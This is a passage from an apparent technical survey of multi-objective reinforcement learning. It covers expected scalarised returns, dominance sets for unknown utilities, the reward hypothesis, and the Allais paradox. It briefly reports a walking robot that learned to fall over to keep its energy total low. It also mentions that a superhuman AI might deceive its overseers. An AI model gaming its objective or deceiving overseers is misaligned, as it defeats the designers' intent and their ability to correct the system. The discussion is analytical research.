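In the maze, the nonlinear methods do clearly better. The difference of 3 with two goals is on a logarithmic scale, so the product of the two totals is typically about 20 times as large. The robot results are less favourable: ESR-IQL scores about 2% and 12% higher than the weighted sum on the ant but 17% lower on the walker. This is probably because the utility there rewards specialising in one objective, and a weighted sum with all its weight on that objective trains a specialist directly. Nonlinear methods should help most when the utility rewards balance within a run, as it does in the maze.

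Neither offline method is consistently better under ESR. ESR-IQL leads on the three-goal maze and the ant, but on a running robot that has to cover ground with little energy, AETDICE scored 45.8 and ESR-IQL 22.0. ESR-IQL is simpler and a reasonable first choice for a plain ESR problem, since AETDICE's added complexity is needed only when h is nonlinear. AETDICE does show an advantage in that case. On the ant with expert data, it scored 13.69 on the sum of the logarithms of the two average utilities, compared with 13.05 for the best weighted sum, so its product of the averages was about 1.9 times as large.

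The growth of the augmented state is a bigger problem in offline learning. The guarantee behind AETDICE requires the data to cover every reachable combination of state, time, accrued return and action. If a hospital's records contain thousands of patients on the strong drug but few who changed to the mild one after side effects, the policy has little data from which to learn that switch. Each further objective adds another dimension to cover. *AETDICE* acknowledges this limitation, and also that runs recorded for one trade-off may be poor examples for another.

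### Small tests and a given utility function

These results are not enough to rank the four families. Hayes and colleagues compared tree search with EUPG, but *AETDICE* compares only offline methods, and the experiments use different environments and utility functions. None of the multi-objective tests described here has more than four objectives. The tests on the mazes and the taxi use three seeds each, enough to detect the large gap between linear and nonlinear methods but too few to settle small differences between the nonlinear ones.

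All the algorithms also take u as given. *AETDICE* includes a case where that caused trouble. A walking robot was trained to maximise

distance^0.1 / energy^0.9,

where both totals cover the whole episode. The robot often fell over. A fall ends the episode early, which keeps the energy total small. Adding a second utility for upright posture, and combining the two with a nonlinear h, kept the robot on its feet.

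Besides the problem with the utility function, the scores suggest that the robots trained only to maximise the original formula failed to do so. They scored 0.107 with AETDICE and 0.128 with ESR-IQL, while the robot that was also trained to stay upright scored 0.330 on the same formula. If falling had been the best way to maximise the formula, a robot with an additional goal could not have scored higher. The designer could not have detected this failure by watching the first two robots fall.

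## What can be decided when the utility function is unknown?

All the algorithms described so far need a utility function u before they start, but sometimes one isn't available yet. For example, a clinic may have to prepare treatment plans before it meets the patient, and the patient may find it easier to compare finished plans than to answer questions about gambles. Hayes and colleagues, in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, divide such problems into three phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm computes a set of policies without u. In the selection phase, the user's preferences become known and the user picks the policy that suits them best. In the execution phase, the agent follows that policy.

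To serve every user, the set must contain at least one best policy for each utility function u that a user might have. Its minimum size depends on what the designer assumes about u and on whether users care about SER or ESR. Under ESR, the algorithm must also provide each policy's return distribution, because a user with a nonlinear u can't calculate expected utility from the average return.

### Sets based on average returns

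Suppose the learning phase finds the first four policies in this table, with returns written as (relief, comfort). The scores are for a user whose utility is the smaller of the two totals.

| Policy | Possible returns | Average | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relief-heavy | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| comfort-heavy | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| steady | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| variable | (3, 1) or (1, 3), ½ each | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
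| coin toss between the first two | (5, 1) or (1, 5), ½ each | (3, 3) | 3 | 1 |

If u is a weighted sum, the set needs only policies from the convex hull, which consists of the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Here these are *relief-heavy* and *comfort-heavy*. With weights w₁ and w₂, the better of the two scores at least 3(w₁ + w₂), while *steady* and *variable* score 2(w₁ + w₂). The same hull works under both SER and ESR because the two criteria agree for weighted sums. The hull may contain several policies that are best for the same weights, and only one of them needs to be kept. The resulting smaller set is called the convex coverage set, and Rodriguez-Soto notes that deterministic stationary policies are always sufficient to build it.

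If u is increasing but otherwise unknown, the usual answer is the Pareto front, the set of policies with undominated average returns. This is right under SER, because an increasing u always gives a dominating average a higher utility, so no user needs a dominated policy. Each average on the front is also best for some user, such as one who gets a large bonus for reaching at least that level on both objectives. Without the coin toss, all four policies are on the front.

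### What a coin toss is worth

The coin toss removes *steady* and *variable* from the front, because its average of (3, 3) dominates their (2, 2). A user who maximises SER loses nothing by this, because tossing the coin scores 3. Röpke and colleagues mention a general result from Vamplew and others that if policies may randomise, mixtures of policies on the convex hull produce every Pareto-optimal average.

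Under ESR, as shown earlier, a random choice between two policies only averages their scores, so it never scores higher than the better one. The user in the table gets 1 from the coin toss and 2 from *steady*. If an algorithm keeps only the convex hull and users have to mix the policies themselves, this user gets half of the utility they could have had.

Tossing coins during the run doesn't help an agent with memory either. It could make all the tosses in advance, follow the resulting deterministic policy and get the same return distribution, so a set for ESR needs no randomised policies. Tossing coins can partly make up for a lack of memory, though. In the earlier example, where a single state offers (1, 0) or (0, 1) twice, an agent without memory has a chance of taking one of each only if it tosses a coin.

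### The vaccine that averages leave out

The Pareto front can omit the best policy under ESR even if nobody tosses coins. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traveller who must choose one of five vaccines, each with uncertain ratings for safety and effectiveness from 0 to 5. Two of them matter here:

| Vaccine | Possible ratings (safety, effectiveness) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) 5%, (2, 1) 5%, (3, 2) 10%, (4, 2) 80% | (3.7, 1.85) |
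| 3 | (1, 0) 10%, (1, 3) 10%, (3, 4) 20%, (5, 4) 60% | (3.8, 3.5) |

Vaccine 3 has the highest average on both objectives, so it is the only vaccine on the Pareto front. But it has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while vaccine 1's safety rating is never below 2. Suppose a traveller's utility is the sum of the two ratings, minus 20 if safety is below 2. The expected utility is then 5.55 for vaccine 1 and 7.3 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.3 for vaccine 3. A system that offered only the Pareto front would leave out vaccine 1, the better choice for this traveller.

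### Comparing whole distributions

A set for ESR therefore needs a rule for discarding policies based on their return distributions. For a single objective, economists have long used first-order stochastic dominance. A return X dominates a return Y in this sense if F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z, where the cumulative distribution function F_X(z) is the probability that X is at most z. X is then at least as likely as Y to exceed any given threshold, and every user with an increasing u gets at least as much expected utility from X. Conversely, if X does not dominate Y, some user with an increasing u strictly prefers Y.

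Hayes and colleagues extend this to several objectives using the joint distribution function F(v), the probability that the return is at most v on every objective at once. X *ESR-dominates* Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every vector v, and the inequality is strict for at least one v. The ESR set contains the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates. In the vaccine example, the ESR set consists of vaccines 1 and 3.

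Röpke and colleagues say that X *distributionally dominates* Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v and X strictly dominates Y, in the single-objective sense, on at least one objective. Without the second condition, some users could be indifferent between X and Y. The policies that no other policy distributionally dominates form the distributional undominated set (DUS). This set always includes the Pareto front, because a policy that distributionally dominates another also has an average that Pareto-dominates the other's.

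### Do all users with an increasing utility function agree?

Hayes and colleagues state that if X ESR-dominates Y, every user with an increasing u prefers X. The earlier policies P and Q are a counterexample. P gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal chance, and Q gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance.

| v | F(v) for P | F(v) for Q |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | ½ | 0 |
| (10, 5) or (5, 10) | ½ | ½ |
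| (10, 10) | 1 | 1 |

Q's joint distribution function is never above P's and sometimes below it, so Q ESR-dominates P. Suppose a user's utility function is u(x, y) = xy + 0.1(x + y), which strictly increases in both objectives as long as returns are not negative. P's expected utility is then ½ · 102 + ½ · 0 = 51 and Q's is 1, so an algorithm that discards P because Q dominates it would discard the far better option for this user.

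The quantity 1 − F(v) is the probability that *at least one* objective exceeds its threshold in v. Q does well on this measure because one objective is always high under Q. But the measure doesn't show how often both objectives are high together, which is almost all this user cares about.

One way to repair the claim is to compare more probabilities. A set of return vectors is an upper set if, for every vector in it, it also contains all vectors at least as high on each objective. "Both totals are at least 5" is an upper set, and so is "the totals add up to at least 5". Every increasing u gives X at least as much expected utility as Y exactly when X is at least as likely as Y to land in each upper set. This holds because the returns whose utility under an increasing u is above any given level form an upper set. F covers all the upper sets when there is one objective, since they are just the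 returns above a threshold, but it covers only a few of the possible shapes when there are two. *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions* (2013) describes orders based on joint distribution functions as weaker than the usual multivariate stochastic order, which uses all upper sets. By the full test, neither P nor Q dominates the other, which is the right answer because users disagree about them.

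When there are finitely many possible returns, the full test doesn't require listing the upper sets. X passes exactly when its possible returns can be paired with Y's, splitting probabilities where necessary, so that X's return is never lower than Y's on any objective. Linear programming can check whether such a pairing exists. Vaccine 1 passes this test against each of the three vaccines that Hayes and colleagues discard, so the flaw in the general claim does not affect that example.

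The other repair is to restrict the users. P and Q have the same distribution on each objective taken separately, and for such a pair integration by parts gives, for smooth u,

E[u(P)] − E[u(Q)] = ∬ (∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂) · (F_P − F_Q) dx₁ dx₂.

Here F_P − F_Q is ½ on the square from 0 to 10 and zero elsewhere. The cross-derivative of xy + 0.1(x + y) is 1, so the integral is ½ · 100 = 50, which is the difference between the expected utilities, 51 and 1. If the cross-derivative is nowhere positive, the integral cannot be positive, and no user with such a utility function prefers P. When the separate distributions also differ, the formula has extra terms, which for an increasing u favour the policy with the lower distribution function. So with two objectives, the test by F is valid for the correlation-averse users described earlier, whose utility functions are increasing and have a cross-derivative that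 is never positive. With three or more objectives, the higher-order mixed derivatives must also have the right signs.

For users who see the objectives as complements, the matching test compares the probability that all objectives exceed their thresholds together. It ranks P above Q, the reverse of the first test. *Stochastic ordering in multivariate extremes* (2022) defines the two as the lower and upper orthant orders, and *Cone distribution functions and quantiles for multivariate random variables* (2016) describes them as two versions of first-order dominance. Because such results need conditions on second derivatives, *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance* (2018) already sorted utility functions by the sign of the cross-derivative.

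### Which condition the papers state

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* contains both the correct conditions and the incorrect claim. Its Theorem 3 assumes a cross-derivative that is never positive. Its first definition of ESR dominance compares the probabilities of exceeding each level of utility for every increasing u, which amounts to checking all upper sets. Nobody can compute utilities when u is unknown, so Hayes and colleagues replace this comparison with two practical tests but keep the words "for all monotonically increasing utility functions". One test uses F, and the other compares the probabilities of getting a return that Pareto dominates v. They treat the two as interchangeable, but the second does not rank Q above P, because P gives a return that Pareto dominates (5, 5) half the time and Q never does.

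A two-page abstract by Hayes and colleagues gives only the version with F, again for all increasing utility functions. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) also calculates ESR dominance from distribution functions.

Röpke and colleagues are more careful, including the condition on the cross-derivative in their theorem and giving a counterexample to the general claim in their appendix. One policy gives (2, 4) with probability ⅔ and (4, 2) otherwise, and the other gives (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4) with equal probability. The first dominates by F, but under a smooth utility function close to the product of the totals, its expected utility is 8.55 and the second's is 9.74. Rodriguez-Soto nevertheless cites them as proving that any user with a strictly increasing u prefers the policy that dominates by F.

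The claim still fails with their extra requirement about single objectives. The requirement does stop Q from dominating P, since the two are equal on each objective taken separately. But if Q yields 11 instead of 10, it distributionally dominates P, and the DUS excludes P even though the user above still scores P at 51 and the improved Q at only 1.1.

### How large the sets become

Hayes and colleagues tested their method only on one-step problems with five options. For each option, their algorithm counts how often each return vector occurs, and it keeps trying the options that currently look undominated. Averaged over ten runs, it identified the correct two vaccines after about 120,000 trials. That is far more than any clinic could run, so the method needs a simulator. Hayes and colleagues also helped the algorithm by supplying the size of the correct set, which it uses to decide how much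 to explore.

For problems with several steps, Röpke and colleagues then developed DIMOQ, an algorithm that keeps a set of return distributions for every action in every state. To update a set, it picks one stored distribution from each state the action can lead to, adds the reward, and weights the results by the probabilities of the states. It does this for every combination of picks, then removes the dominated distributions. This early pruning is safe for the users their theorem covers, because F still ranks two distributions the same way after the same reward is added to both, or after both are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportion.

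The number of combinations grows quickly. If an action can lead to two states with ten distributions each, there are 100 ways to continue. DIMOQ therefore rounds the distributions and groups similar ones when a set exceeds a fixed size, so its results are approximate.

Röpke and colleagues ran it on randomly generated problems with two objectives, five of each size:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
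| States, actions, steps | 5, 2, 3 | 10, 3, 5 | 15, 4, 7 |
| Average running time | 1 min 21 s | 1 h 49 min | 17 h 1 min |
| Policies in the DUS | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Left after pruning by mixtures | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| On the Pareto front | 40% | 6% | 3% |
| On the convex hull | 36% | 3% | 1% |

Pruning by mixtures relies on the fact that, under ESR, tossing a coin to choose between two policies never gives a user more expected utility than the better of the two. Suppose a toss between X₁ and X₂ dominates Y. Every user covered by the theorem then gets more expected utility from the toss than from Y, and so also prefers X₁ or X₂ to Y. None of them needs Y, even if neither X₁ nor X₂ dominates it alone. In the table of treatments, the toss between *relief-heavy* and *comfort-heavy* eliminates *variable* but not *steady*. A linear program can be used to check, for each policy, whether a mixture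 of the others dominates it. Röpke and colleagues call what remains the convex distributional undominated set.

*Variable* is on the Pareto front if policies may not randomise, so this pruning can remove a policy that a user of SER would want, although it never did so in the experiments. For ESR, the size of the result is a more pressing problem. In the large problems, roughly 340 policies remain, about fifteen times as many as on the Pareto front, and a patient won't read through that many return distributions. The selection phase therefore needs its own method for finding out what the user wants. Röpke and colleagues expect real problems to have more structure than random ones, so the random problems may exaggerate the difficulty.

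In one generated problem, for a user whose utility is the product of the two totals, the best policy on the Pareto front has an expected utility of 34.87, while a policy in the larger DUS has 49.59. For a user whose utility is the smaller of the two totals, the same DUS policy raises expected utility from 5.37 to 6.49.

But both of these users treat the objectives as complements, so the guarantee for the DUS covers neither of them. The product has a cross-derivative of 1, and the smaller total rises only if the lower objective does. The improvement over the Pareto front is real, because the policy exists and anyone can compute its score, but DIMOQ may have discarded a policy that both users would have preferred. To be sure of keeping the best policy for them, DIMOQ would have to prune by how often both objectives are high together.

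## Is a single scalar reward enough?

Keeping the objectives separate makes learning slower and can leave the user with hundreds of policies to choose from. Most of reinforcement learning avoids both problems by rewarding the agent with a single number at each step. This practice is based on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

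The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a utility to each complete history but doesn't break that utility down into steps, so it doesn't prove the hypothesis. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that the theorem treats every history as a separate outcome. If any of ten transitions can happen at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories to score, while a reward function needs only ten numbers, one for each transition.

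A designer can always define the reward for a step as how much that step raises the utility of the history so far, which generalises the telescoping reward from earlier. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this makes the hypothesis trivially true for anyone who satisfies the four axioms. But such a reward may depend on the run's entire history. It is harder to determine when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, is enough.

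### The missing axioms

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom they call memorylessness, which says that an agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. Write t·L for the lottery in which transition t happens first and lottery L follows. The axiom requires that

t·L ≽ t·M exactly when L ≽ M,

for all lotteries L and M that start in the state where t ends.

The proof of what follows from this is short. Take a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function u that gives the empty history a score of 0, and fix a transition t. We can score each future L by u(L) or by u(t·L). By memorylessness, both scores rank the futures identically, and both are expected utilities. Two such scores for the same preferences can differ only by a positive factor and a shift, so

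u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t) · u(L), with m(t) > 0.

Here r(t) is the utility of a run that stops right after transition t, and m(t) is the weight on everything after t. Each transition therefore needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a process with returns of this form an affine-reward Markov decision process. If m is below 1 and the same for every transition, it is the ordinary discount factor.

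Exponential utility is an example where the multiplier varies. With u(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ and no discounting, a reward of y followed by a future total of x gives

u(y + x) = (1 − e⁻ʸ) + e⁻ʸ · u(x),

so the multiplier is e⁻ʸ. This is the utility function for which an agent needs no record of its accrued return, although its utility is not a sum of step rewards.

To obtain the plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces every multiplier to be 1. Bowling and colleagues state a version that is easier to interpret. For any two futures A and B, the agent must be indifferent between

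½(t·A) + ½B and ½(t·B) + ½A.

In both lotteries, A and B each happen half the time, and t also happens half the time. The lotteries differ only in whether t delays A or B. An impatient agent that prefers A to B would rather delay B, so it violates this condition.

Their general axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows for impatience by changing the odds. It requires indifference between

(t·A + γB) / (1 + γ) and (t·B + γA) / (1 + γ),

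where γ may depend on t and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = ½ and A is better than B by 8 units of utility. Putting t first must then reduce the difference to 4. The first lottery gains ⅔ · 4 by having A after t, and loses ⅓ · 8 by having B without t, so the two amounts cancel.

Together with the four basic axioms, this gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. Allowing every γ > 0 makes Bowling and colleagues' axiom equivalent to memorylessness. They state the equivalence for every γ ≥ 0, but it fails when γ = 0 is allowed, because an agent with γ(t) = 0 doesn't care what happens after t, whereas memorylessness requires it to keep its preferences about the future. Zero is a useful value because it can mark the end of an episode.

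Under one reading of the reward hypothesis, it holds for preferences that satisfy all five axioms and fails for the rest. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing what an agent should do.

### Several objectives break memorylessness

If utility is the smaller of two totals, the agent's ranking of two possible next rewards can depend on what it already has:

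| Accrued return | Utility after (1, 1) | Utility after (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 1 | 4 |

No reward and positive multiplier can reproduce this reversal, because r + m · 1 is always greater than r + m · 0.

The problem affects far more than this one function. Suppose there is no discounting, any reward vector can follow any other, and u is an increasing function of the totals with u(0) = 0. Memorylessness then requires

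u(x + y) = u(y) + m(y) · u(x).

The order of the two rewards does not affect their total, so swapping x and y must give the same utility. It follows that (m(x) − 1)/u(x) has the same value, k, for every x, and hence

1 + k · u(x + y) = (1 + k · u(x)) · (1 + k · u(y)).

If k = 0, utilities add up and u is a weighted sum. Otherwise, 1 + ku turns sums into products, so 1 + ku must be the exponential of a weighted sum. In both cases, the agent needs only one weighted sum of its rewards, so an agent whose preferences are memoryless in this sense has, in effect, a single objective.

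Even a plain sum of objectives can fail if the agent discounts them at different rates. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference one might consider rational. They also credit him and two co-authors with a proof in 2022 that some multi-objective problems do not reduce to a scalar objective. Suppose an agent discounts objective 1 by 0.9 per step and objective 2 by 0.5, then adds the two totals:

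| When the reward arrives | Value of (1, 0) | Value of (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| now | 1 | 1.5 |
| after two steps | 0.81 | 0.375 |

The agent prefers the second reward now and the first one later. A scalar reward can represent this preference only if it depends on the time step. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the scalar reward for a vector (a, b) at step t has to be a + (5/9)ᵗ · b, which discounts the first reward by 0.9 per step and the second by 0.5.

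### What a larger state can repair

A task from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), discussed by Bowling and colleagues, illustrates both the problem and the usual repair. An agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. This becomes a problem with two objectives if the agent visits each state once, action a gives reward (1, 0), action b gives reward (0, 1), and utility is the product of the two total rewards. The policies ab and ba then have utility 1, while aa and bb have utility 0.

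For any scalar reward that depends only on the state and the action, however,

V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb),

because each side contains the same four rewards. The two good policies therefore cannot both score higher than the two bad ones. If the second state is split in two, according to the first action, the difficulty disappears. The designer can pay 1 for completing the pair and nothing otherwise.

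A designer who would accept either good policy doesn't need to split the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of +1 for a chosen policy's actions and −1 for all others makes any deterministic stationary policy optimal, but the designer must already know the policy to write this reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore require a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so how the reward ranks imperfect ones matters during training.

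Adding the accrued return to the state makes a scalar reward sufficient for ESR, as described earlier. The resulting problem also satisfies path-obliviousness, the strictest axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, under which only the first and last states of a run matter, as in chess. The reward for moving between two states is then the difference between their potentials. The telescoping reward has this form, with u(y) as the potential.

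This is compatible with a theorem by Skalse and Abate, which keeps the original states and covers all conceivable sequences of states and actions. They prove that, for γ ≥ ½, if two Markov rewards rank all these sequences identically, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Under these conditions, no Markov reward can turn a return G into √G or −e⁻ᴳ. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way, but object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail to write the reward. The telescoping reward avoids this objection because it requires only u and a running total.

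Adding information to the state does not help with SER, which can rank a coin toss above both of the options it mixes. No expected score can do that. Skalse and Abate prove the general result: if a Markov reward ranks policies exactly as some rule based on their average returns does, then some weighted sum of the objectives produces the same ranking. Among the rules this excludes are lexicographic orders and counting how many averages reach their targets, apart from trivial cases. (Their exceptions for the smaller average are incomplete. If the second objective always pays twice the first, the smaller average ranks policies as the first objective does, even when returns can be positive or negative and neither average is always the lower one.)

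A scalar reward also cannot fully represent preferences that violate independence, even with a larger state. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and wants a high average return with a penalty for variance. If the score is the average minus four times the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which gives a total of 1 every time. They attribute the difficulty to their own axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state does allow a scalar reward with the same best policy, for instance one based on u(G) = −(G − 1)², but it cannot reproduce the whole ranking. A sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0, yet an even chance of either scores −½, which ranks it below both sure outcomes, and no expected utility allows that.

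Other goals concern what an agent could do, such as Skalse and Abate's example, "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In a building with one-way doors, a designer can penalise entering any room from which there is no way back. If someone then reverses a door, the same reward may penalise the wrong rooms. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for every known environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the goal depends only trivially on what the agent could do.

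### Which objectives can express which rankings?

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One way can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. In this comparison, the designer may choose the rewards freely instead of taking the objectives as given.

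Subramani and colleagues find that maximising the expected utility of the return (ESR) is exactly as expressive as assigning an arbitrary score to every possible run and taking the average, even with a single objective. For example, if the possible transitions are numbered from 0 to 8, each gives its own number as a reward, and γ = 0.1, then a run with transitions 3, 0 and 7 has a return of 3.07. The return identifies the whole run, so the utility function u can give each run any score. Such a function would be useless for learning, because runs with almost the same return can have completely different utilities. They acknowledge that the result depends on allowing arbitrary functions.

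SER can express any score that depends on a policy's distribution over runs, provided it has a separate objective for each possible transition. An environment with 100 states and eight actions could require 80,000 objectives. In this comparison, SER is strictly more expressive than ESR. For example, it can reward a policy for reaching a goal with a probability of at least 50% without giving extra credit for a higher probability. Under ESR, a run that reaches the goal would need a higher utility than one that doesn't, so a higher probability would always be better.

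The painkiller example, where SER could not distinguish *careful* from *contrary*, is consistent with this result because those policies use memory. Two stationary policies that make every transition equally often also have the same distribution over runs, but two policies with memory may not. Suppose an agent starts in the left or right room with equal chance, passes through a hallway and then chooses a room. One policy always chooses the room it has not visited, and another tosses a coin. Both make each transition equally often on average, so SER must score them equally, however many objectives it has. ESR can prefer the first policy because it always visits both rooms. With memory allowed, each criterion can express rankings that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues leave a full comparison for such policies to later research.

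Other ways of stating an objective have their own limits:

| Objective | What it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Discounted scalar reward | A score that jumps after an arbitrarily small change in the policy |
| Reward machine (reward based on a finite memory of the run) | The same kind of jump |
| Long-run average reward | A preference about only the first few steps |
| Linear temporal logic (each run satisfies a formula or does not) | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
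| Any ranking of average return vectors | A preference between policies that differ only in states they never reach |
| Any numerical score for each policy | Some lexicographic orders |

The jumps can matter in practice. If a robot has a fixed chance of leaving a safe area at each step, the probability that it stays there forever is 1 if that chance is zero and 0 if it is any higher. A formula for "always stay in the safe area" captures this difference, while a very small chance of leaving barely changes the expected discounted reward. Subramani and colleagues found no option that is both more expressive than all the practical alternatives and easy to optimise, though they did not study how hard each one is to optimise.

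### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities arise when an agent maximises a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. The paper distinguishes this claim from the reward hypothesis. In one of its examples, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and deceive thieves. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected might lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and set up a company.

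Silver and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They consider multi-objective learning a special case whose solutions usually do not generalise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. They add that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal policies and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order.

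The objection to weighted sums does not show that scalar rewards are inadequate. In Silver and colleagues' model, the environment's next observation can depend on the entire history, and the reward is one of these observations. The environment can therefore give the telescoping reward for a nonlinear u. The objection about lexicographic orders still applies.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and the value the brain places on food rises with hunger. But a scalar reward for food can also rise with hunger if it depends on the animal's state. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced these separate drives, and that an artificial agent might develop its own in a similar way. They argue that building the drives in is more practical. That is a reason to choose their design,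 but it doesn't settle whether a scalar reward could have produced the same behaviour.

The best example for Silver and colleagues is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance influence against territory without a separate reward for either. In Go, the chance of winning determines how much influence is worth a given amount of territory. A self-driving car has no comparable result that determines how many minutes of travel time are worth a small risk of injury. Someone has to make that judgment before a scalar reward can represent it.

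A larger state is not enough if the utility function u is unknown or may change. Suppose utility is the smaller of two totals, and an agent records only the utility of each run. Runs with returns of (4, 4) and (4, 9) are both recorded as 4. If the user later decides that the sum matters, the runs are worth 8 and 13, but the agent can't recover those values from its record. An agent that keeps the vectors can rescore its old runs, or learn policies for several utility functions from the start.

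Vector rewards also make decisions easier to explain. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the right trade-off is unknown and ask a person or shut down. Afterwards, the people responsible could see what it gave up and choose another policy, sometimes without retraining. A designer can get part of this benefit by recording the reward vectors while training the agent on a scalar, but explaining what another action would have led to also requires separate predictions for each objective.

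Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument is weaker. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of an AI system that turns everything into paperclips, and argue that separate objectives make it easier to include safety and ethics. But separate objectives help only if the designer thinks of the right ones. An agent that maximises both the number and the roundness of its pebbles is no safer than one that maximises the number alone. They also say that their approach does not guarantee control over a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

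Learning from a scalar reward can be slow even when the reward represents the goal perfectly. In the fish-and-wood problem, a cook who has gathered wood but caught no fish has received no telescoping reward, so nothing indicates to the cook that the wood will be useful. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent will need, but they allow it to learn from other signals to help maximize its reward. The cook could therefore learn to predict fish and wood separately and still be judged by the number of meals.

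## Should a sequential agent obey the independence axiom?

No scalar reward can fully represent preferences that violate the independence axiom, so a designer has to decide whether such preferences are worth keeping. The best-known challenge to the axiom is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. They can be written as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

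| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many choose A because it makes them rich for certain. They then choose D because its prize is five times as large as C's, and its 10% chance of winning feels about the same as C's 11%.

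No utility function fits both answers. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.1u(500) + 0.9u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two conclusions contradict each other. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The pairs differ only on tickets 12 to 100, where both options in a pair pay the same. By independence, those tickets should not affect the choice.

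How often people give these answers depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. In 1989, Conlisk asked 236 people about imaginary prizes of millions of dollars. Of these, 44% chose A and D, 7% chose B and C, and the rest were consistent with expected utility. When Conlisk presented the options in three stages to a group of 212, 72% were consistent. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller with a top prize of about $28, more than 90% were consistent, whether the money was real or not.

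The violation can even reverse. Compared with A, option B moves ten tickets up to the top prize and only one down to nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that B and C become the more common violation when the experimenter splits the tickets about equally. In one such experiment, 56% chose B and C and only 3% chose A and D. Allais's other problem, in which people switch to the riskier option when the chances of winning shrink by the same factor in both options, also depends on the design, according to Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*

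These experiments show what people choose, which doesn't settle what they should choose. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the common answers himself and later decided they were mistaken. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) quotes the comparison he used. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 adds a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Other people look at the algebra and keep their answers. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed calling behaviour irrational only if the person would want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that standard, Savage's original answers were irrational, but the answers of people who keep theirs are not.

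A defender of the axiom can also say that "nothing" is a worse outcome in B, where the person was almost sure of a fortune, than in D. Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2, and subtract 2 for the disappointment of ending with nothing in B. Then A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.99, while D has 0.12 and C has 0.11, so A is preferred to B and D to C. Adding disappointment to the outcomes is like adding fairness to the outcomes of a coin toss, and it has the same weakness.

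### The same choices in two stages

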